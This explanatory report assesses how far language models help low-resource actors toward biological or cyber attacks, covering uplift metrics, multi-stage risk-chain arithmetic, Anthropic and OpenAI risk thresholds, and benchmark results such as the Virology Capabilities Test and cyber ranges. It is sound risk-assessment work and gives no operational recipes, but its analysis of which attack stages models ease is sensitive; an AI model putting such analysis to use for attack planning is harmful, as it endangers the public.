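# Biological and cyber misuse of language models by people with few resources: threat models, evidence and safeguards

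## Who low-resource actors are and what uplift means

Large language models are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to answer questions, write code and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer. The companies that build the most capable models sell access for a modest subscription, and some developers give their models away. For several years, researchers, governments and these companies have asked whether the models could help people without training or money make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) describe specialised expertise as one of the most important historical barriers to biological weapons and argue that language models may be lowering it, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*.

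### Low-resource actors and novices

A low-resource actor is an individual or small group with little relevant training, money or institutional support. Examples include a handful of extremists or a petty criminal trying to extort a local business. The term excludes states and funded laboratories, which can hire experts, buy equipment and wait years for a result.

Novices and experts raise different worries. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the capabilities the company treats as dangerous, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it helps novices create known threats. One way to reach the higher "Critical" threshold is to help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat.

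People who work on biological risk often bring up Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released the nerve gas sarin on three Tokyo commuter lines in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. A September 2026 Irish Times article, *Artificial intelligence*, describes the fear that AI could lower the barriers for similar groups. The example fits only loosely, because sarin is a chemical weapon and because Aum's trained scientists and considerable money put it at the upper edge of the low-resource category, if it belongs there at all.

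Researchers cannot recruit terrorists for a study. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run human trials of language models, and those interviewees described relying on stand-ins such as students and professionals, whose motives and constraints differ from an attacker's. The usual stand-in is a "novice", a participant with little or no experience in the field under test. Where "little" ends is up to each study:

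- Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, admitted people with no more than two weeks' hands-on laboratory experience in the relevant techniques. Half of them came from biological fields.
- Zhang and colleagues, whose tasks all took place on a computer, accepted people who reported little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Of their 57 participants, 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program.
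- *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study, drew on employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States with no prior experience.
- OpenAI calls anyone with "a basic relevant technical background" a novice. An older version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, that company's equivalent document, avoids the word and speaks of people with basic technical backgrounds, giving an undergraduate science or engineering degree as its example.

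A biology graduate with a summer of laboratory work could count as a novice under OpenAI's definition but be too experienced for Hong and colleagues. A philosophy graduate could count as a novice in either trial but not meet OpenAI's description. A finding about one of these groups does not necessarily hold for another. The company definitions may also change, because OpenAI is rewriting its framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

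Skill with AI is separate from skill in biology or hacking. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected a person who had never used an AI tool to benefit little at first, but possibly a good deal six months later. Hong and colleagues gave every participant four hours of training in using language models before the trial began. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants already had experience testing and prompting language models.

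Technical skill may also no longer be the right thing to measure. After reviewing accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic concluded that low-risk and high-risk actors now differ in "orchestration" (roughly, how well someone directs tools through a whole operation) rather than in technical skill. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* found instead that coding assistants mostly help criminals who are already skilled. Both may be right about the people they studied. Calling someone "low-resource" describes their starting point and doesn't settle how far they can get with a model.

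### Better than what?

Uplift is how much better people do with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. Comparing them with people who have no resources would exaggerate the model's effect, because a model that recites a page of a textbook would look dangerous even if a search engine finds the same page in a minute.

Trials therefore give the control group (the participants without AI) ordinary internet access, though keeping AI out of it now takes some effort. Hong and colleagues blocked language models on the devices and the network. Zhang and colleagues told their control group to use a search engine's plain web results, because the normal page may open with an AI-written summary. Internet access without AI is becoming unrealistic, and a trial that uses it for comparison measures the contribution of AI as a whole rather than what a new model adds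 to the tools people already have.

Uplift can also be measured against other baselines. OpenAI uses a fixed baseline of unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before the public had capable chatbots. A company deciding whether to release a model might prefer to compare it with models that anyone can already get. The drawback is that this baseline rises with each new model. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem, because each model improves only slightly on the last and nobody notices how large the total improvement has become.

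Would-be cyber attackers can already find a lot of help on the ordinary internet. The Edinburgh researchers describe most cybercrime as heavily industrialised and reliant on automated tools and ready-made assets. Without AI, a petty criminal can often use a finished product made by somebody more skilled, so a fair comparison has to include such products.

### The two measures of uplift

There are two simple ways to put a number on uplift. Write P for the probability of success:

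- Difference = P(success with AI) − P(success without AI)
- Ratio = P(success with AI) ÷ P(success without AI)

If 10% of people succeed at a hypothetical task with the internet alone and 14% succeed when they also have a model, the difference is 4 percentage points and the ratio is 1.4. Both figures are correct, but "40% more likely to succeed" sounds much worse than "four more people in a hundred".

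The ratio and the difference diverge more as success becomes rarer, so readers can judge very little about danger from a ratio without the starting probability. If a model raised the chance of completing a very hard project from 1 in 100,000 to 4 in 100,000, the ratio would be 4, far above the 1.4 of the easier task. But the difference would be 0.003 percentage points, and 99,996 attempts in 100,000 would still fail.

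The importance of a difference in success rates also depends on how many people try. If N people would make an attempt with or without AI, the expected number of extra successes is N × (P(with) − P(without)), where P is the probability of success. A difference of four percentage points means 40 more successes across 1,000 attempts, but only 0.2 across five. The model may also change N by encouraging people who would otherwise never have started. The expected number of extra successes is then N₁ × P(with) − N₀ × P(without), where N₁ and N₀ are the numbers who try with and without AI. A trial can easily miss this second effect because its organisers decide how many people take part. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) still report something somewhat similar in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. The help to novices was strongest on the first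 questions of each task, which they call "onboarding" uplift.

Some papers report a third figure, the odds ratio, which is easy to mistake for the plain ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In the invented example they rise from 10:90 to 14:86, so the odds ratio is about 1.47, while the plain ratio is 1.4. The gap between the two grows as success becomes more common. Zhang and colleagues describe their novices as 4.16 times more accurate with AI, but the interval they give for that figure is for an odds ratio. Their adjusted accuracies are about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, so the plain ratio is closer to 3.4 and the difference is about 12 percentage points.

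All these figures are averages, so a gain of four points could mean that everyone improved slightly or that a few people improved a lot. The second case is more worrying for misuse, because one capable attacker may be enough to cause harm. Uplift can also be negative, as when a model misleads people or wastes their time. Besides success, some trials record how long people took or how many steps they finished before they gave up.

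### What "with AI" covers

A chatbot answers in text, which the person has to understand and act on. An agent is a language model that uses tools and carries out many steps by itself towards a goal. For instance, Claude Code is an Anthropic program that lets a model write code and run it on the user's machine.

The distinction matters a great deal in cyber. "Script kiddies", attackers who cannot write their own code, used to depend on programs written by better programmers. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent can now produce and run such programs on request. When the agent does nearly all the work, P(success with AI) is close to the agent's own success rate and depends very little on the user's skill.

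A hosted model runs on servers belonging to its developer or another provider, which can monitor use, refuse requests and close accounts. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The developer cannot monitor the downloaded copies or recall them. Google DeepMind (2025) notes that access to a model's weights makes it possible to remove most safeguards, so developers also worry about thieves copying the weights of hosted models.

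A trial's result depends on the safeguards in place. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, which are separate models that read requests or answers and flag or block those they classify as harmful. Their trial therefore comes closer to measuring what the models could contribute than what a member of the public would have got from the protected product. In the cyber trial by Aguirre and colleagues, half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, so its estimate already includes some effect of safeguards.

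### Why biology and cyber belong together, and where they part

The same models serve biology and cybersecurity, and in both fields the useful knowledge is dual use, meaning that it serves legitimate and harmful ends. The Irish Times quotes Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, as saying that the information behind a bioweapon also goes into an antidote or a vaccine. Similarly, an engineer repairing software has to find the same flaws that a thief looks for. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* quotes Anthropic as conceding that beneficial and harmful uses of biology are often difficult to tell apart. A developer that blocks everything an attacker might want will therefore also block many doctors and security engineers.

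Cyber and biological attacks require very different work. A cyberattack can take place entirely on computers, and an attacker who fails may lose only a few minutes before changing the code and trying again. Making a biological agent means handling living material in a wet lab, a laboratory for physical experiments, where a mistake may not show for days. Much of this work depends on tacit knowledge, practical know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to put into text. The Los Alamos pilot study starts from the view that a lack of skill holds back untrained people in biology more often than a lack of knowledge does. They also need access to a laboratory and materials, which OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* calls a barrier, though not an absolute one.

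Biological and cyber misuse also differ in frequency and severity. In OpenAI's framework, the risk from a "High" biology model is more frequent terror attacks by non-state actors using known biological agents, while the risk from a "High" cyber model is mostly more of the attacks that already happen. Anthropic alone banned 832 accounts for breaking its cyber rules between March 2025 and March 2026. Known attempts at biological attack are few, but a single success could kill thousands. Four points of uplift would thus mean a steady flow of extra break-ins in cyber and a slightly higher chance of a disaster in biology. The contrast has limits, because OpenAI's "Critical" cyber threshold concerns models that could let one person attack military or industrial systems with catastrophic results.

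Cyber is also much easier to test than biology. Researchers can build a practice network, set a model or a novice to attack it, and see whether the attack works. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risk, told The Irish Times that detecting a similar jump in biology would typically require "costly and slow wet-lab experiments". Steph Guerra of the research institute RAND points out in the same article that nobody can run a test in which a person actually builds a bioweapon. Biology trials therefore use harmless substitutes and test steps separately, and readers have to judge how much this affects the results.

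### Kinds of evidence

No single method avoids these problems. Paskov and colleagues observe that benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, often leave out the person using the model and on their own predict real-world effects poorly. Red-teaming, in which experts probe a model for dangerous behaviour, does involve people but often lacks the controlled comparison needed to show what the model changed. Randomised trials provide that comparison but are narrow. One of the interviewees warned that finding no uplift on one path to an attack does not rule out uplift on paths nobody studied.

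| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about attack paths | Where would-be attackers are likely to get stuck, and where a model might help | How often anyone would get through |
| Tests of models alone | What a model knows or can do, with quick comparison between models | Whether a novice could draw out that ability and use it |
| Controlled trials with people | Whether access to a model changed performance on the chosen task | How real attackers would behave, or what later models would add |
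| Records of real misuse | That people try, and some of what they use models for | Attempts that nobody detected; usually, what the same people would have managed without AI |
| Forecasts | What informed people expect where no experiment is possible | Whether those expectations are correct |

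## How threat models break an attack into stages

A threat model describes who might attack, in what stages, and where a language model could change the outcome. Steph Guerra of RAND gives only a broad outline of a biological attack, in which the attacker must obtain materials, make and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. She says that getting information out of a model is "one small step" on this long pathway, and that there are technical, operational and motivational barriers throughout.

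### The risk chain

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, turned this kind of list into a calculation. They wanted to know whether biological risk comes mainly from the many people with few resources or from the handful of actors with a lot of power. An actor in *Who Should We Fear More* starts with an intention and causes a biological event only by getting through each of N steps. The chance of the event is therefore the product of the chances at the steps. Bringing in the number of people and the size of the damage gives a formula for expected harm:

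Expected harm = number of potential attackers × chance that each one tries × (chance of passing stage 1 × … × chance of passing stage N) × harm if the attack succeeds

A language model could affect any of these terms. Guerra asks, for example, whether a model might motivate someone to cause harm, which would raise the second term. Most research concerns the chances in the brackets, which a few hypothetical figures can illustrate.

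| Five stages, hypothetical chances | Chance of passing all five |
|---|---|
| 0.3 at every stage | 0.24% |
| One stage doubled to 0.6, the rest at 0.3 | 0.49% |
| Every stage raised by 1.4 times, to 0.42 | 1.3% |
| One stage at 0.001, the rest at 0.42 | 0.003% |
| One stage at 0.001, the rest certain | 0.1% |

In a five-stage model, doubling the chance of success at one stage doubles the chance that the whole attack succeeds, while multiplying the chance at every stage by 1.4 raises it about 5.4 times (1.4⁵). A language model that helps a little at every stage can therefore matter more than a tool that helps a lot at one. Researchers cannot distinguish the two with a trial that covers a single stage.

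If the chance of passing any one stage stays near zero, so does the chance that the whole attack succeeds. In the last row, the attacker is certain to pass four stages but still fails 999 times in 1,000. *Who Should We Fear More* reports a similar result for steps of unequal difficulty, where the hardest step limits the actor most.

This is reassuring only if somebody knows which stage's figure is near zero, and how near. If that figure is 0.01 instead of 0.001, the total is ten times higher. Experts disagree about which stages are difficult. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for instance, acknowledges that they disagree about how important tacit knowledge is.

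### Repeated tries in cyber

A cyber attacker can often repeat the whole chain with little effort. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. An attacker with a 1% chance against each of 200 targets has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰).

Defenders have to reduce the attacker's chance of success per try, or the number of tries, by a lot to make much difference. Halving the chance per try, to 0.5%, still leaves the attacker with a 63% chance of at least one success. Cutting either the chance per try or the number of tries to a tenth of its original value would lower that to about 18%.

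Attackers may also be able to repeat one stage without going back to the beginning. In the first row of the table, the attacker has a 0.3 chance at each of five stages. With five tries at each stage, the chance of passing any given stage rises to 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, and the chance of passing all five rises from 0.24% to about 40%. Repeated tries take the user little effort with an agent, since the model can keep trying while the user does something else.

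An attacker can also retry a biological attack, but each attempt is slow and expensive, so far fewer are possible. Three complete attempts, each with a 0.24% chance of success, give a total chance of 0.7%. The same modest improvement in a model could therefore lead to successful cyberattacks much sooner than to successful biological attacks.

### Where the multiplication goes wrong

Multiplying the chances of passing each stage assumes that the stages are independent, meaning that passing one does not change the chance of passing the next. That assumption may be tolerable for a single actor of known ability, but it fails badly when researchers average over people of very different ability.

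Suppose an attack has five stages, and a quarter of would-be attackers have a 0.9 chance of passing each one while the rest have a 0.1 chance. The average at every stage is 0.3, and multiplying the five averages gives a 0.24% chance of finishing. But each attacker in the more able quarter has a 59% chance of finishing, so the average for the whole group is about 15%, roughly sixty times higher. A study that tested different people on each stage and multiplied the average results would arrive at the lower figure.

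Mistakes can carry over from one stage to the next, so someone who appears to have passed an early stage may have made a later one impossible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 models describes exercises in which experts and non-experts used the model to plan attacks. Users who knew how to challenge its recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward.

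A chain of stages covers only the path its author thought of, and attackers can sometimes bypass a stage. For example, a criminal who buys a finished hacking tool doesn't need to write one, so the difficulty of writing it no longer prevents the attack, even if that stage looked close to impossible.

The 87% figure for repeated tries has the same weakness, because it assumes that the attacker's chances against each of the 200 targets are independent. If the attacker's tool instead works either on every target or on none, with a 1% chance that it works, then the chance of success is still 1% after 200 tries. Real cases presumably fall somewhere between the two.

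For these reasons the chain is more useful for finding out which numbers matter than for predicting how many attacks will succeed.

### Anthropic's thresholds: CB-1 and CB-2

AI companies use threat models to decide when a language model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI each define their thresholds by choosing an actor and an outcome, then asking whether the model could enable that actor to cause that outcome. Neither company defines its thresholds as a product of probabilities.

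Anthropic prioritises biological threats with pandemic potential because the damage could be so large that the expected harm is substantial even if very few people attempt an attack. It gives chemical weapons less weight because an attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to reach the same scale, which would give the authorities chances to notice.

Anthropic has two thresholds in this area, where "CB" stands for chemical and biological:

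- **CB-1** concerns known weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophe.
- **CB-2** concerns novel weapons. The actor is "a well-resourced team", and the model reaches the threshold if it can stand in for the rare specialists whom the team would otherwise have to recruit.

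The CB-2 threat model in Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* covered "moderately resourced" actors, including teams with expert backing. Anthropic (2026) changed the actor when it revised the threshold on 26 May to "better track the threat model of concern". CB-2 verdicts from before that date are therefore based on a slightly different threshold from later ones.

Anthropic treats all its recent leading models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, as having CB-1 capabilities. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1, with looser safeguards for vetted users. Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes the threshold, so it applies the protections as a precaution. Its *Risk Report* gives three reasons: nobody knows exactly who the attackers would be or how skilled, experts disagree about tacit knowledge, and testers have to use harmless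 stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

Anthropic has not placed Opus 5, Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.1 in CB-2, but its models are now close to that threshold. In *Claude Fable 5*, the June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company called its verdict "much less clear" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold because the model had weak original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, was poorly calibrated and made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

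That verdict rests partly on the opinions of a few experts. They rated the help they got from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 stands for a world-leading expert. Two chemistry experts considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. The biologists' median was 2, and nobody gave it a 4. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, highlights this dependence on human-intensive evaluations. Because the experts' ratings can differ by three points on this scale, a slightly different choice of experts might make the model look much safer or much more dangerous.

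### OpenAI's thresholds: High and Critical

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework sets two capability levels for both biology and cyber. A "High" model significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and a "Critical" one opens a route with no ready precedent. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

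| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, to novices ("anyone with a basic relevant technical background") so that they can create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with equipment attached, carries out the full making of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention |
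| Cyber | Removes bottlenecks to larger operations, by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or by automating the discovery and use of relevant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal alone |

Both biology thresholds mention a person, a novice for High and an expert for the first route to Critical. The cyber thresholds describe only what the model does by itself, so they depend little on the user's skill. This makes the threat from low-resource actors much more direct, if they can get access to the model and past its safeguards.

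OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for cyber capability. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for its next model, Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, rated Astra Critical, making it the first model at that level. In November, OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model for vetted security researchers, Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, was rated High.

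Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for approved life-science organisations, has exactly the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer requests. OpenAI rates it Critical in cyber and one level lower, High, in biology and chemistry. The same model can thus come close to carrying out a cyberattack on its own, while in biology it helps a user who still has to do the work.

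The tests behind these ratings cover much less than the definitions do. OpenAI treats a score of 80% on one test of risky biological knowledge as an indication of High capability. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85% after OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer to account for ability that safety training may hide. With such adjustments, the model passed the indicative score on three of four tests. OpenAI cautions that these tests measure specific abilities and do not fully assess the capacity to cause biological harm.

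OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before the release of a model that reaches the High threshold, and also during development for one that reaches Critical. Until OpenAI has specified sufficient safeguards for a Critical model, it must halt further development. In August, when OpenAI could not yet rule out that Astra had reached Critical, it paused whatever internal work on the model did not meet its strengthened security requirements.

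*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that the High biology threshold does not specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. If 10,000 novices tried, that would be the difference between one success and 10,000. The commentary also points out that AI could greatly strengthen human hackers before it automates anything, and that the High cyber threshold might miss this.

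The same commentary expresses little concern about misuse of hosted models, because people would probably notice small-scale misuse before anything large happened. This seems reasonable for cyberattacks, since attackers make many attempts and some leave traces. It's less convincing for biology, where Anthropic says it prioritizes the threat partly because there may be no early warning signs.

### Novices or trained people?

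CB-1 and OpenAI's High biology threshold both concern people with fairly little training. Some people who work on biosecurity think this is the wrong group to measure. A trained biologist knows what to ask and can tell a good answer from a bad one, so biologists will probably get dangerous help from a model before beginners do. If developers wait until novices succeed in a trial, they will learn of the danger late.

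Anthropic's testing of Mythos 5.1 gives this argument some support. The company's STEM fellows, who tried to design a dangerous agent with the model, also reported that they needed their subject knowledge to phrase questions that got useful answers.

Novices far outnumber experts. In a country of 300 million people, 200,000 of whom hold biology doctorates, the ratio is about 1,500 to 1. If one person in a million would attempt mass murder given the means, the country would contain 300 such people, of whom an average of only 0.2 would hold a biology doctorate.

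Whether that advantage is decisive depends on the number of stages. With five independent stages, it disappears if a biologist is about 4.3 times as likely as a novice to pass each one, because 4.3⁵ is roughly 1,500. With ten stages, being about twice as likely is enough, because small differences in skill compound in the same way as small amounts of uplift.

In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson reached a similar conclusion from more general assumptions. They assumed that a few actors have great power and very many have little (a power-law distribution), and that the chance of passing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. In their model, if a biological event occurs, the culprit is likely to be a powerful actor, even though weak ones are far more common. But as the number of steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely source.

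Montague (2023), replying to Sandberg and Nelson's paper, says it attributes most of the danger to graduate students and amateur biohackers. According to the paper's abstract, that is true only for short chains of steps. Montague also notes that Sandberg and Nelson conceded that their conclusion might be overturned if one step were much harder than the others.

AI agents could shorten the chain by carrying out several steps themselves, leaving fewer for the user to complete. This would help unskilled attackers, who are the larger group, more than skilled ones. Such automation has advanced much further in cyber than in biology, so the argument that risk grows with the number of unskilled attackers is stronger for cyber.

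The people a model helps most, in relative terms, are also different from the people who are most dangerous. An expert with a 0.9 chance at each of five stages has a 59% chance of overall success, and even perfect help could multiply that by at most 1.7. A novice with a 0.3 chance at each stage becomes three times as likely to succeed if a model raises one stage to 0.9, but still fails more than 99% of the time.

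Someone with a 90% chance of success at each of four stages and a 1% chance at the fifth has a 0.7% chance overall. If a model raises the weak stage to 90%, the overall chance becomes 59%, ninety times as high. The largest uplift in biology may therefore go to people with considerable training and one particular gap. The phrase "basic technical background", which both companies use, covers some of these people, but a trial of complete beginners would not include them.

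The critics seem right that novice trials alone give poor warning of biological misuse. The trials are still worth running, because if models helped novices a lot, many more people could attempt an attack.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo sarin attack, had money and members with graduate degrees in biology and chemistry. It also pursued anthrax and botulinum toxin as weapons, but had very limited success with either.

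Aum's resources must have improved its chances at several stages, but in biology they were not enough. How much a language model would have helped depends on what the group lacked. If it lacked advice that a good specialist could have given, Aum would closely resemble the person with one gap, and a capable model might have made an enormous difference.

If Aum Shinrikyo lacked practical skill, written answers would have helped it less. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy compares having instructions without practical skill to having a soufflé recipe without being able to bake one. He also counts the cultural prohibition on biological weapons as an obstacle. In the risk chain, this prohibition lowers the chance that anyone attempts an attack, though it did not stop Aum.

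The US Department of Justice concluded that one man, Bruce Ivins, sent the anthrax letters that reached American politicians and journalists in 2001, and that he used the resources of the government biodefence laboratory where he worked. If that is right, a single trained insider got further with a biological weapon than Aum Shinrikyo, a rich organisation with its own scientists. Aum's failure is therefore weak evidence that biology is too hard for small groups, and somewhat better evidence that money and degrees cannot make up for one missing ability.

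## Tests of what models can do without a human

In a capability test, or benchmark, testers give a language model questions or tasks with a known correct outcome and record how often it succeeds. They usually run the whole set several times, because a model can answer the same question differently each time, and compare the average with the scores of human experts. No novice takes part, so the result does not measure uplift.

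Developers rely on these tests because they are cheap and quick. Software marks most of the answers, nobody has to recruit participants or hire a laboratory, and testers can give a new model the same test as an old one. SecureBio had early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for only eight days in April 2026, which was enough for four sets of biology questions, two sets of computer tasks and about 22 hours of conversation between the model and three experienced biologists. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, found that automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of the biological evaluations Anthropic had reported for its latest models, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

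A model that refuses a question gets no marks for it, even if it could have answered correctly. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of SecureBio's questions about especially dangerous human pathogens, so its raw score on that test is almost meaningless as a measure of knowledge. Developers often give testers a version with some safeguards switched off.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures how well a model can solve practical problems that arise in virology laboratories. It has 322 questions, many of which include an image. According to the OECD's *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* (2025), the test's developers came from SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety, the MIT Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC. They wrote the questions with 57 virologists, many of whom drew on problems from their own experiments. The questions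 test tacit knowledge that is hard to find through a web search, and they leave out openly hazardous material. To answer a question correctly, the model must pick every correct answer from a list.

The Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialties that they had not written or reviewed. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8%. When o3 was compared with each virologist on the questions that person had been given, it did better than 94% of the virologists.

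In this comparison, o3 answered difficult written questions about laboratory work better than nearly all the specialists who took the test. The experts' low average doesn't measure how well virologists do their jobs, because the questions are deliberately obscure and a virologist with a failed experiment can examine the samples, ask a colleague and try again.

Scores have continued to rise in 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports a score of about 54%, slightly above GPT-5.5's 52% in April. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports 57.4%.

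| Who took the test | VCT score |
|---|---|
| Virologists, on their own specialties | 22.1% |
| o3 (April 2025) | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release version (April 2026) | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | about 54% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | 57.4% |

The differences between the last three rows are too small to rank the models, partly because testers do not always use the same questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, puts the full test at 279 questions instead of 322 and reports results only for the 107 that need no image.

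GPT-5.5 scored higher than every virologist who took the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), but it still got almost half the questions wrong. A novice would struggle to tell which answers were wrong.

SecureBio also has a harder test, World-Class Bio, on knowledge that only a few specialists have. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on it, about nine points more than GPT-5.5, and also outscored every human expert. These comparisons with experts are rough because experts often answer only some of the questions. For example, one expert who outscored the early version of GPT-5.5 on World-Class Bio had answered only two questions.

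### LAB-Bench and ProtocolQA

LAB-Bench, a 2024 benchmark from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests whether a model would make a useful research assistant in biology. Its tasks include finding facts in papers, reading figures and working with DNA sequences. Because a competent assistant could also help a malicious user, developers use parts of the benchmark to measure danger, although it was not designed for that.

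ProtocolQA is the part about laboratory protocols, the written instructions for an experiment. An expert takes a working protocol and introduces an error that would clearly ruin the result. The model reads the altered version, is told what went wrong in the experiment and has to find a correction. By April 2025, o3 had scored 78% and human experts 79%, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025).

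The original benchmark was multiple-choice. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder successor with more than 1,900 tasks. Most require the model to write its own answer, and many require it to find the relevant document first. The new protocol questions use longer protocols, and the model may name only one error, so it cannot list every possible fault. Across the groups of tasks that both versions cover, accuracy was 26% to 46% lower on the new one, depending on the model.

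That drop suggests that the format explains much of the earlier near-perfect scores. Current models still do fairly well on the new questions. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) reports 62% for Gemini 3 Pro and 59% for Claude Opus 4.6 on the new protocol set, both with tools such as web search.

Ho and Berg consider the VCT much more informative about biological risk than LAB-Bench. They doubt that the errors deliberately inserted into the protocols in LAB-Bench's ProtocolQA resemble the ones people make in a laboratory, and they point out that an attacker could look up the correct published protocol. The second objection seems the more serious one, but it applies less to the VCT, whose questions concern problems that can arise even when someone has the right instructions.

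### The UK government's biology tests

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, draws on two years of the institute's tests and covers models released up to October 2025. AISI has more than 280 open-ended questions in biology and a similar number in chemistry. It keeps its questions private, which makes them less likely to appear in a model's training data.

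People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology questions. Models first passed that score in early 2024, and the best later beat it by 60% in relative terms, which means getting about 61% of the questions right (38% × 1.6). On the questions about fixing failed experiments, experts scored 44% and the best models did almost 90% better, or a little under 84%.

The UK AI Security Institute also asked models to write full protocols and had other language models grade them out of ten. A score below five meant that something essential was missing. Models began to pass in late 2024, and the institute confirmed in a laboratory that some of the protocols were workable. In a separate study, non-experts were more likely to write a workable protocol with a model than with the internet alone.

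By mid-2025, models were outperforming experts at diagnosing problems from photographs, such as one of a contaminated dish. This matters for novices, who may not know how to describe what they see. The same models could find the parts of a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but still struggled to design one from start to finish. By late 2025, models had passed expert level in tests of many of the biological abilities that a novice might draw on, but they remained unreliable at longer tasks.

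### Cyber tests

Cyber tests can check results more directly than biological tests can. Testers often hide a short piece of text, called a flag, inside a computer system, and returning the flag shows that the model got in. The model works as an agent, so the test resembles real misuse far more closely than a written question about a virus does.

The UK AI Security Institute sorts its tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. In early 2024 the best models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks, which need less than a year of experience. In 2025 the figure reached 50%, and for the first time a model completed some expert-level tasks, which typically need more than ten years of experience.

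The institute also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete in half of their attempts, measured by how long a human expert would need. That length rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. The institute estimates that it doubled about every eight months, or grew about 2.8 times a year (2^(12/8)). It describes eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time, so the real growth may have been faster.

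Tests of separate tasks can still overstate a model's ability, because a real attack requires many steps in the right order. The UK AI Security Institute therefore builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to find a series of flags that together make up an attack. In its 2025 results for one range with nine flags, models increasingly found the easiest of the first three flags but seldom found the other two.

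That changed within months, in 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one of the institute's ranges in 3 of 10 attempts and later in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be due to chance. Even at the lower rate, three independent attempts would give a 66% chance of at least one success.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results on two benchmarks in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Astra, which OpenAI rates Critical for cyber capability, scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, compared with 78.5% and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the older flaws may have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI also built a version of ExploitBench from flaws dated June to August 2026.

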